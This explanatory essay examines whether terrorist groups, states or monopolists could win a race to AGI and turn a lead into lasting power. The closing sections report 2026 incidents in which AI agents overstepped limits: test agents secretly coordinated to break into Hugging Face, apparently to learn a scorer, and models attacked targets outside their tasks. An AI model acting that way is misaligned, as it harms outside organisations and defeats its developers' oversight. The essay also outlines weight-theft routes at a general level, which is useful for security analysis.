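# Malicious or self-interested winners of a race to AGI: terrorist groups, states and monopolists

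## What winning a race to AGI means, and who could win it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at the same work. Several companies in the United States and China are trying to build AGI, and each hopes to get there first. The usual worry about such a race is that the competitors neglect safety to save time. Another worry is that the winner might be a terrorist group, a state that seeks to dominate other states, or a company or inner circle that serves only itself.

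Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. It does not determine whose goals those should be. Loss of control refers to harm from AI acting against the wishes of the people who run it, while misuse refers to harm from AI doing what its user wants. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* makes much the same distinction, between "misuse risks" that come from human decisions and "accident risks" such as a takeover by a misaligned system. Its first example of misuse is people using an aligned AI to wage a war destructive enough to cause extinction. Better alignment therefore would not protect against a winner with bad intentions, and it would make that winner's AI more dependable.

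*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks into four categories: malicious use, the AI race, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs. A malicious winner of the race falls under the first two.

### Three things "winning" can mean

Winning a race to AGI most plainly means building it before anyone else does, but that may be worth little if a rival follows a month later. It can also mean keeping a lasting lead or gaining power over everyone else.

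People often assume that winning in the first sense means winning in the second. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the Precipice*, expected the first mover's advantage to be decisive, because the system's capabilities would grow exponentially and others would struggle to catch up. That expectation depends on an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) also considered the case where the first mover loses its lead because several AGIs with different owners appear at about the same time. This could happen if the design leaks, if rivals were already close, or if the creator gives it away. The result could be a "war of AGIs", or a stable balance like the one after the Second World War.

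Stead and Hobbs give the most careful definition of the third sense in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. On their account, power concentration is extreme when three conditions hold: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power, the holders use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that got far ahead and used its lead only to sell software would meet at most the first condition.

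A lasting lead might give its holder power over everyone if it amounted to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it was large enough to overpower all rivals combined. But Stead and Hobbs also list ways that people who never led the race could gain power. They could hack the leading systems, give them a hidden loyalty to a particular person, or seize control of them through policy, force or coercion. A government that never trained a model or a handful of insiders could win in this sense.

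### Malicious, self-interested and careless winners

A malicious actor aims to harm others. A self-interested actor seeks power or wealth and accepts harm to others as a side effect. A careless actor seeks neither harm nor power but fails to take precautions. These types are easy to tell apart in theory but harder to tell apart in particular cases.

A cult that wants the world to end could steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The real precedent for such a purely malicious group is Aum Shinrikyo, whose members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Hendrycks and colleagues count 13 dead and 5,800 injured, and give the motive as bringing about the end of the world. Afanasjeva and colleagues, looking for incentives that would work on every competitor, hoped that even a malignant actor is presumably motivated not to harm itself. A group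 that wants everyone dead has no such motive, although a cult may expect its own members to survive.

A state that acts out of fear of a rival is harder to classify, because it wants safety. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, arguing that the US was only six to nine months ahead of China and so "every month counts". But if such a state wins and disarms its rival by force to feel safe, the rival's people suffer much as they would under a conqueror. The winner has accepted their suffering to secure its own position, which makes it self-interested by the definition above.

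The fear still matters for prevention, because reassurance might restrain a state that acts out of fear but not one that wants conquest. Even so, reassurance may achieve little. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations had placed Chinese models behind American ones throughout the past year, yet people kept talking about China catching up. Qian concludes that the problem is more psychological than technical. If that is right, measuring the gap will not alone reassure anyone.

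The third case is a company that means well but will not give up control. In GoodAI's roadmap, an imaginary company, C1, keeps AGI to itself. Everyone else depends on whether it shares the gains, which could create an economy of abundance, or keeps them, which would make society very unequal. The company still counts as self-interested despite its good intentions, because it holds on to power and accepts that others lose their say. Stead and Hobbs's definition also depends on whether people can contest and reverse the arrangement, not on motive. One could object that a kind monopolist does little harm. Martin includes a category for futures in which a stable order locks in "okay" values that nobody can then improve, but enters only question marks for their severity and plausibility, because so much depends on one's philosophical assumptions.

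A laboratory that skips its safety tests is a different kind of bad winner from the other three, because the damage comes from losing control of the system rather than misusing it. In the first scenario of the 2018 roadmap, C1 builds AGI while others are still racing, grows anxious, deploys the system before anyone has assured its safety, and loses control of it. Nobody intended harm or used the system to gain power. A careless laboratory can still make misuse by others possible. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that openly releases an AI with biological research skills, hoping to save lives, and someone else who adapts it to make a weapon. When any one group can release such a system, the least cautious group determines whether it is released.

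### Where the three scenarios come from

In the terrorist scenario, a small group with malicious aims builds or obtains AGI. In the state scenario, a government uses it to impose its will on other states. In the monopolist scenario, a company or a few people at the top of a company or government keep the technology and the power for themselves.

Versions of all three go back at least to a workshop in Prague on 29 May 2017. The AI Roadmap Institute, founded by the AI company GoodAI, held it at GoodAI's head office with six participants, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The group used two kinds of diagram to map possible futures. The first was a vertical timeline of the period before AGI exists, with actors, actions and risk factors grouped around each state of affairs. The second, which GoodAI had prepared beforehand, was a branching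 diagram that starts when an actor labelled C1 develops the first AGI. Each node is a state of affairs, and each link is a decision by one of the main actors. Afanasjeva and colleagues give a company, a government and a "rogue actor" as examples of these actors. Traffic-light colours show how well each branch ends.

The participants wanted to know how to keep competitors from neglecting safety, so a bad winner was one of many branches. The 2018 roadmap went a little further, describing a scenario in which C1 has bad intentions and a monopoly. C1 could then use the AGI to conquer the world, and its competitors would be unlikely to stand a chance. GoodAI made this scenario deliberately extreme to provoke discussion and did not estimate its probability. In another branch, C1 loses interest in the world and leaves Earth to explore the universe without anyone noticing. The exercise is good evidence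 of what people were imagining in 2017 and 2018, but it doesn't show that any of it would happen.

Martin asked which rivals developers who care about safety should most want to beat, and listed other laboratories, governments, corporations, hackers and terrorists. In the accompanying stories, a dominant firm called AdvanTech manipulates the media to protect its monopoly, and adherents of a totalitarian ideology use a lead in AI to rule the rest of humanity. In the terrorist story, drones, cyberweapons and AI-designed pathogens become widely available and rogue actors acquire them, but no terrorist group reaches AGI first.

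### The competitors at the end of 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, compete to lead the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Their newest flagship models came out within eight days of each other. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

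Which of them leads depends on the test. Fable 5.2 took first place from Carbon on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. Nobody has clearly won the race by building AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave Fable 5.2, Astra and four other models real tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

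None of the leading American companies holds a lasting lead. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In late April 2026 it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155.1. At 14 points a year, Google and Anthropic were between two and three months behind OpenAI, and Meta between three and four. These figures overstate the distance, because Google's model was two months older than OpenAI's, which accounts for nearly all of its deficit, and the uncertainty ranges of all four scores overlap.

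The order between countries has been steadier. Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI puts the Chinese lag at seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Epoch measures the lag from public release dates. American companies often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lag, based on a personal estimate.

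China stays close to the US in AI partly by relying on American technology. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, closes about half of that gap. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the US, which includes gains from distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. A trailing country that depends on the leader in this way may find it harder to take the lead than to stay close behind.

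Reports from the autumn of 2026 disagree about whether China is catching up in AI. In October, El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), drawing on work by Bloomberg Businessweek, described China as closing the gap fast and ahead on several indicators. Its main evidence was Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July and that nearly equalled Anthropic's best at a fraction of the cost. Businessweek also had seven models build a website for an invented coffee shop. Kimi K3 did it for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. Most of the seven produced a fully working site, so the test compares their prices but doesn't show how far apart they are on hard problems.

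By late November, Tom's Hardware expected in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag would grow to as much as nine months, because the US had tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms and American companies had hardened their models against distillation. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that gap comes from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's tests that put the Chinese models somewhat further behind.

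For a terrorist group, the most important gap is between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general figure. On 3 December the best open-weight model, again Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

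Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in computer security, where misuse is an obvious concern. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the strongest open-weight model on security tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

None of these numbers is very reliable to the month. As the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, models arrive in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier frontier models, and the lag depends on which of them is used to measure it. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, GPT-5 had come close to that score eight months earlier and Gemini 3 Pro had passed it five months earlier. Raschka counts from the first closed model to match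 or exceed the score, which tends to make the lag look short. Epoch's four-month estimate corresponds to a gap of 8 ECI points, which would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year.

Another problem with public benchmarks is that developers can tune their models to them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two. The post describes its data as imperfect and notes that some companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would inflate the difference.

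None of these rankings includes a government or a terrorist group. A government could enter the race by commanding or seizing companies on its territory. A terrorist group would have to steal a current frontier model, but it could download an open-weight model that roughly matches what the frontier companies were selling three to seven months earlier, or somewhat longer ago if the private tests are accurate.

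## Whether a lead in AI could become control over everyone else

Every scenario in which one winner takes everything assumes that a lead in AI can become a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. He separates having the advantage from using it, according to *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) chapter summary for an online reading group. The holder could choose whether to use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* raises the prior question of whether anyone could build an AI technology that would give one of today's superpowers such an advantage.

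A company or state that is ahead in AI today would gain control over everyone else only if its lead grew as AI improved, it turned better AI into military or economic power, its rivals failed to stop it in time, and its own AI kept following its orders. These conditions depend on one another. A lead that grows very quickly gives rivals less time to react, but it also gives the leader less time to check its own systems.

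### How a three-month lead could grow or shrink

According to KatjaGrace's summary, leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. Whether a gap of that size matters depends on how capability grows.

Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, one of them three months behind, and a single number measures how capable their AI is. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's AI is always 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable as the follower's, though the absolute difference grows. If capability instead rises by the same amount every year, the ratio falls from 1.33 one year after the leader starts to 1.03 after ten years.

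The lead grows only if progress is faster than exponential. The simplest example is hyperbolic growth, where the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of capability. Capability is then inversely proportional to the time left until a date at which the formula gives infinity. The follower reaches that point three months after the leader, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is (time left + 0.25) / time left, where time left is the number of years until the leader's date.

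| Time left before the leader's limit | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 year (about five weeks) | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 year (under four days) | 100 | 3.8 | 26 |

No real system grows to infinity, so how large the gap gets depends on how long growth follows this curve. If the leader hits a ceiling, the follower reaches it three months later and the gap closes. Even an explosive lead is therefore temporary unless the leader uses it to gain a lasting advantage.

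Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead could be decisive even if progress is spread across many projects. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. At the assumed speeds, 30 years of progress would take about four months to three years.

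Kokotajlo described a simple model of how a project could get that far ahead. In his model, projects either publish their innovations or hoard them. Everyone can use published innovations, so the project with the biggest hoard has access to the most, even though the rest of the world combined innovates faster. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

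By his own conversion, though, a three-month lead is worth only 2.5 to 25 years of industrial progress, less than the 30 years he needs. He equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years, but his multiplier gives 5 to 50. His argument works best for a leader that hides its research well enough to widen today's gap. He acknowledges that Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thinks AI projects leak less than whole economies.

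Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, argued the opposite in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post. New technologies usually spread, because their owners gain more from selling them widely than from hoarding them. A small group that keeps a technology to itself will do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology makes the group enormously more productive. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A project with a budget of $100 billion would need only a 100-fold gain to reach the same output.

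One reader, diegocaleiro, objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the whole economy, since overpowering the world's armies would be enough. Christiano replied that after a 1,000-fold gain the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

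The hyperbolic case is a mathematical picture of an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an argument for expecting rapid acceleration. Research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Developers use about 4.5 times more computation in their largest training runs each year. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year, and improvements after training add perhaps another threefold gain. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start growing at close to the AI rate.

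More effort does not guarantee faster progress, because the remaining problems may be harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) bases its condition for accelerating growth on how much the rate of discovery rises when the level of technology rises by 1%, with human labour and computing power held fixed. Growth slows down if the rate rises by less than 1%, is exponential if it rises by exactly 1%, and accelerates without outside help if it rises by more. The paper defines an intelligence explosion more strictly than usual, requiring capability to reach infinity in finite time. In the hyperbolic example, the rate of discovery rises by 2%.

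In traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the rise is well below 1%. AI might be different because better models can help find better algorithms, adding a second feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reported speed-ups among AI engineers, they estimate the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents came out.

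On this estimate, AI is already helping to improve AI, but not enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. The calculation is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues see plenty of evidence that the gain has been increasing. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, positive feedback from AI improving AI does not by itself imply runaway growth, because computing power, energy, data and human decisions can all limit it. AI laboratories already spend much of their computing power on experiments. If a thousand automated researchers have to wait for the same chips, adding another thousand may achieve little. AI might also get much better at improving AI without getting much better at designing weapons or running a company.

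Public scores may not give much warning that AI research is becoming self-amplifying. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be fast without self-amplification. When organisations share improvements, the research community as a whole can become self-amplifying even though no single organisation is. An explosion of that kind could speed up several competitors at once and leave the leader with no great advantage.

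### From better AI to power over others

*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, claims that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. A growing lead could produce that advantage in at least three ways. AI that can replace most workers could multiply a country's output and pay for a larger army. The leader could also build new weapons, such as swarms of drones that act together, or use cyber attacks to disable an enemy's communications and targeting before any fighting begins. Cyber attack is probably the fastest route because it needs the fewest new factories.

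JoshuaFox, commenting on KatjaGrace's summary, cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each by a few hundred men, as examples of small forces with better technology defeating much larger ones. Other readers pointed out that the Spaniards took rulers hostage, recruited many local allies and brought diseases to which their enemies had no immunity. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find local allies too. The conquests show that a small force can win by exploiting an enemy's divisions, but they are weak evidence for what technology can do alone.

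Building a working army also takes much more than a good design. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm still requires factories, production processes and soldiers who know how to use the drones. A clever machine also does not remove disagreements between people in different parts of an organisation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that research will speed up unevenly, with large gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development.

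Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to turning a lead in AI into control over everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it both produced an extremely rapid leap in military capability and stopped other nuclear powers from credibly threatening to retaliate.

Fearon thinks the second condition is very unlikely to hold. The leader would need either to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or to build an almost perfect defence. For a first strike to succeed, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. AI could run better simulations, but the attacker would have no real data to check them against. The defender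 could meanwhile add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide bombs inside the attacker's own country.

North Korea shows how little economic superiority counts against a nuclear state. Its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous, and the United States has not persuaded it to give them up. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

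This is a strong argument against the conquest of a nuclear power, but it is less reassuring for the many countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. Fearon also allows an important exception: if one side could fix the weaknesses in its own computer systems while disabling the enemy's, its conventional forces might become much stronger, at least for a while. Several of his countermeasures take time to build, and an intelligence explosion would reduce the time available. He sets aside the possibility that AI could control the minds of leaders or whole populations, which he regards as fanciful, though he admits that little could be done against it.

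### What rivals could do in time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that rivals who cannot keep up with the leader's research could still prevent it from gaining control by stealing its model. Observers generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. Reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. A theft would erase much of the lead at once, provided the thief had the chips and skill to use the model.

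Rivals can narrow the gap through distillation, as Chinese companies already do. If computing power and data bring smaller gains as AI improves, catching up gets easier than moving ahead. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, an AI at capability level 30 might overpower an opponent at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it could overpower one at level 29.

States that expect to lose might also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres. Aguirre similarly argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that major powers will act if they think an adversary is building a technology that could give it a decisive strategic advantage. To avoid this, the leader would have to finish before its rivals understood what was happening, or convince them that it would not use its power against them. The project would be hard to hide because it depends on enormous data centres, although rivals could still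 misjudge how close it was to success.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The closest historical test is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons, from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The American lead lasted more than four years and involved the most destructive weapon anyone had built, but it did not give the United States control of the world.

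While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, some prominent people wanted it to wage a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union. They included the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter. The government tried a milder approach in 1946 with the Baruch Plan. The United States would have handed its nuclear capacity to an international agency under the United Nations, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their veto on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because the United States and its allies could have outvoted him.

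A war might not have given the United States control either. It had few bombs at first, and they were small by later standards. The Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Lumifer, another reader of KatjaGrace's summary, guessed that losing a few more cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union and might have led Stalin to seize the rest of Europe. The bomb could not occupy a country, so being the only state to have it did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

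The leaders of the United States also had reasons to hold back. Dialogue Review mentions the enormous loss of life and moral harm that bombing 20 Soviet cities would have involved, and the chance that the public would not have supported it. Governments are generally reluctant to risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was catching up. Shulman (2011) notes that the 1949 Soviet test benefited from extensive spying on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Britain had formally taken part in that programme and tested its own bomb in 1952, followed by France in 1960 and China in 1964.

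The comparison with AI is imperfect, as Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also stresses. Nuclear bombs did not help anyone design better nuclear bombs, so the American lead did not compound. In Shulman's view, if an intelligence explosion sped up progress enough, a gap of a few years would let the leading power secure a monopoly with far less spending and loss of life than the United States would have faced in the 1940s. AI might also offer a way to disarm enemies without killing millions, which would weaken the moral and political restraints that applied then.

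Other differences make control harder with AI. The Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons in 1945, while Russia and China can today. Soviet spies stole bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the material for a bomb, whereas someone who steals model weights has a finished product and needs only the computers to run it. Today's leads in AI are also far shorter than the four-year American lead in nuclear weapons. The nuclear case is therefore evidence against the idea that being first is enough, but it doesn't show what would happen if a lead grew as fast as in the hyperbolic example.

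### Keeping control of the winning system

A leader that overcame all these obstacles could still fail if its AI stopped following orders. A system able to overpower every other state could presumably overpower its builders too, and they would then have won the race to AGI without gaining any of the power. Aguirre goes further, arguing that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it, because people could not meaningfully control a system faster and more sophisticated than they were.

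That is a prediction about systems that do not exist yet, but several incidents in 2026 showed how hard it already is to keep AI agents within their instructions. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to learn how the test's scorer worked.

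OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it. In the hyperbolic example, the leader goes from 100 times its original capability to the end of the curve in less than four days. At that speed, a developer that takes a week to notice what its agents have done could not correct them in time.

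Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber-attack filters switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

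The agents were mostly pursuing their tasks by means nobody had approved, and none of this shows an AI system trying to take power from its developer. Some of the tests also had faulty settings or missing safeguards. Developers may learn from these incidents. But the incidents show that a company can build a very capable system without being able to keep it within set limits, and the comparison between the two OpenAI models gives no sign that greater capability solves this problem.

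A leader most needs reliable control of its AI systems when it tries to turn its lead into lasting power. An AI office assistant that ignores one instruction in a hundred may still be useful, but an attempt to disarm a nuclear rival has to work the first time, without a full rehearsal. A few AI agents that exceed their orders could ruin the attempt or start a war.

The leader could slow down to make its systems more reliable, but then it would use up its lead. After the July attack OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A complete halt of that length would use up about a sixth of a three-month lead. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when the risk of losing control of it is, in theory,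 highest.

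## Whether a terrorist group could reach AGI first

A terrorist group has far less money than the companies trying to build AGI, but it can break laws and skip the safety tests that slow those companies down. The forum post *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* describes how one malicious person or group might win. Much AI research is public, so they could learn the methods by reading it. If a laboratory kept the crucial methods secret, they could take a job there and behave well until they had access, or they could hack in, break in or threaten employees. For computing power, they could infect other people's machines and link them into a botnet. Once they had AGI, they would use it without testing, and they could have raw materials ready for it to work with.

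The post puts the chance of this at one in eight if there is a "hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion too fast for others to react to. It assigns a probability of one half to each of three conditions: a malicious actor exists, such an actor gets the code for AGI, and an actor with the code takes control of the world. The writer chose one half out of ignorance, finding each condition about as plausible as its opposite. The result therefore depends on how many steps the argument has. It falls to one in sixteen if there are four steps at one half each: a group would have to want AGI, obtain it, be able to run and direct it, and act before better-equipped defenders responded.

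A commenter on the post instead estimated the odds of each step in a specific plan: meeting Elon Musk through an acquaintance (1%), becoming his trusted ally (0.5%), his company reaching AGI first (2%) and then betraying him successfully (5%). The combined odds are one in 20 million, though the commenter thought total dedication might improve them to one in 10,000. These numbers are also guesses, but the four estimates each address a specific obstacle.

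Few people seem to want to cause as much suffering as possible. Another commenter, citing essays by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argued that anyone determined to do so already has more harmful options than a mass shooting, and hardly anyone uses them. A third pointed to research for the US Department of Justice, which traced most mass shootings to a violent upbringing, a personal crisis and easy access to guns. The original poster accepted this but replied that one exception among eight billion people could be enough. The poster also worried more about sadists than terrorists, because most terrorists want political change and might stop once they had it. A group with a limited political aim also has little reason to spend years pursuing AGI when easier methods are available.

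### Training a model

Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known. It estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 AI chips, equivalent to 28,000 chips running nonstop for a year. The largest runs keep growing, so a group that wanted to reach AGI first would have to plan for a run much larger than Grok 4's.

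The final training run is also a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Staff are expensive as well, and a secret organisation could not offer them shares as AI companies do. In the models that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) examined most closely, research staff accounted for 29–49% of the development cost including their shares in the company, and 19–33% excluding them.

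A follower who learns what works can skip many of the experiments but still needs a lot of money. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

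A botnet would not give a terrorist group enough computing power. Suppose each infected computer did a hundredth of the work of an H100, which is generous for an ordinary home machine. Matching Grok 4's training run would take about 2.8 million of them working for a year without their owners noticing. The real number would be higher, because training requires chips to exchange data constantly and home internet connections are slow. Buying the chips openly would mean dealing with suppliers and power companies, who might ask what the chips were for.

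### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model's weights avoids nearly all of these costs. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), a research organisation that advises governments, explains that weights combine all the computing power, data and better algorithms a developer has put into a model. To use them, a thief needs only the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run it. According to RAND, running models at that time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

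RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways of stealing AI model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. It divided attacks into five levels according to the attackers' resources.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Who could mount it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
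| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies |
| 4 | 100 from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Level three also includes insiders, who have less money and expertise but already have access. A rich terrorist group would not reach level five just by spending more, because attackers at that level also rely on legal cover and on infrastructure that states have built over decades.

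Each security level would probably stop a corresponding level of attacker. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly level three, which is meant to stop terrorist organisations. Anthropic claims to be highly protected against organised cybercrime groups, according to the forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. If these assessments are right, a terrorist group would probably fail to steal a frontier model in any one attempt.

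Even if each attempt would probably fail, the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of attempts. With 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, that chance would be 64%. RAND also counts at least one past leak, and arguably two, of the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing incidents at Meta and Mistral.

The forum post's point about violence also has some merit. RAND's list of attacks includes extortion and armed break-ins, but only its level-five benchmarks call for active protection of executives and of employees who handle sensitive material. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets a target date of 2028 or 2029 for reaching that level.

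Most of the lapses that became public in 2026 involved access to a model, which is worth much less to a thief than its weights because a developer can cut off an intruder who is using a model on its servers but cannot recall a stolen copy. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor in April, on the day of its limited release. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole a key from the evaluation organisation METR in March and used about $600,000 worth of credits for a public model over three weeks. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems for a way into frontier models.

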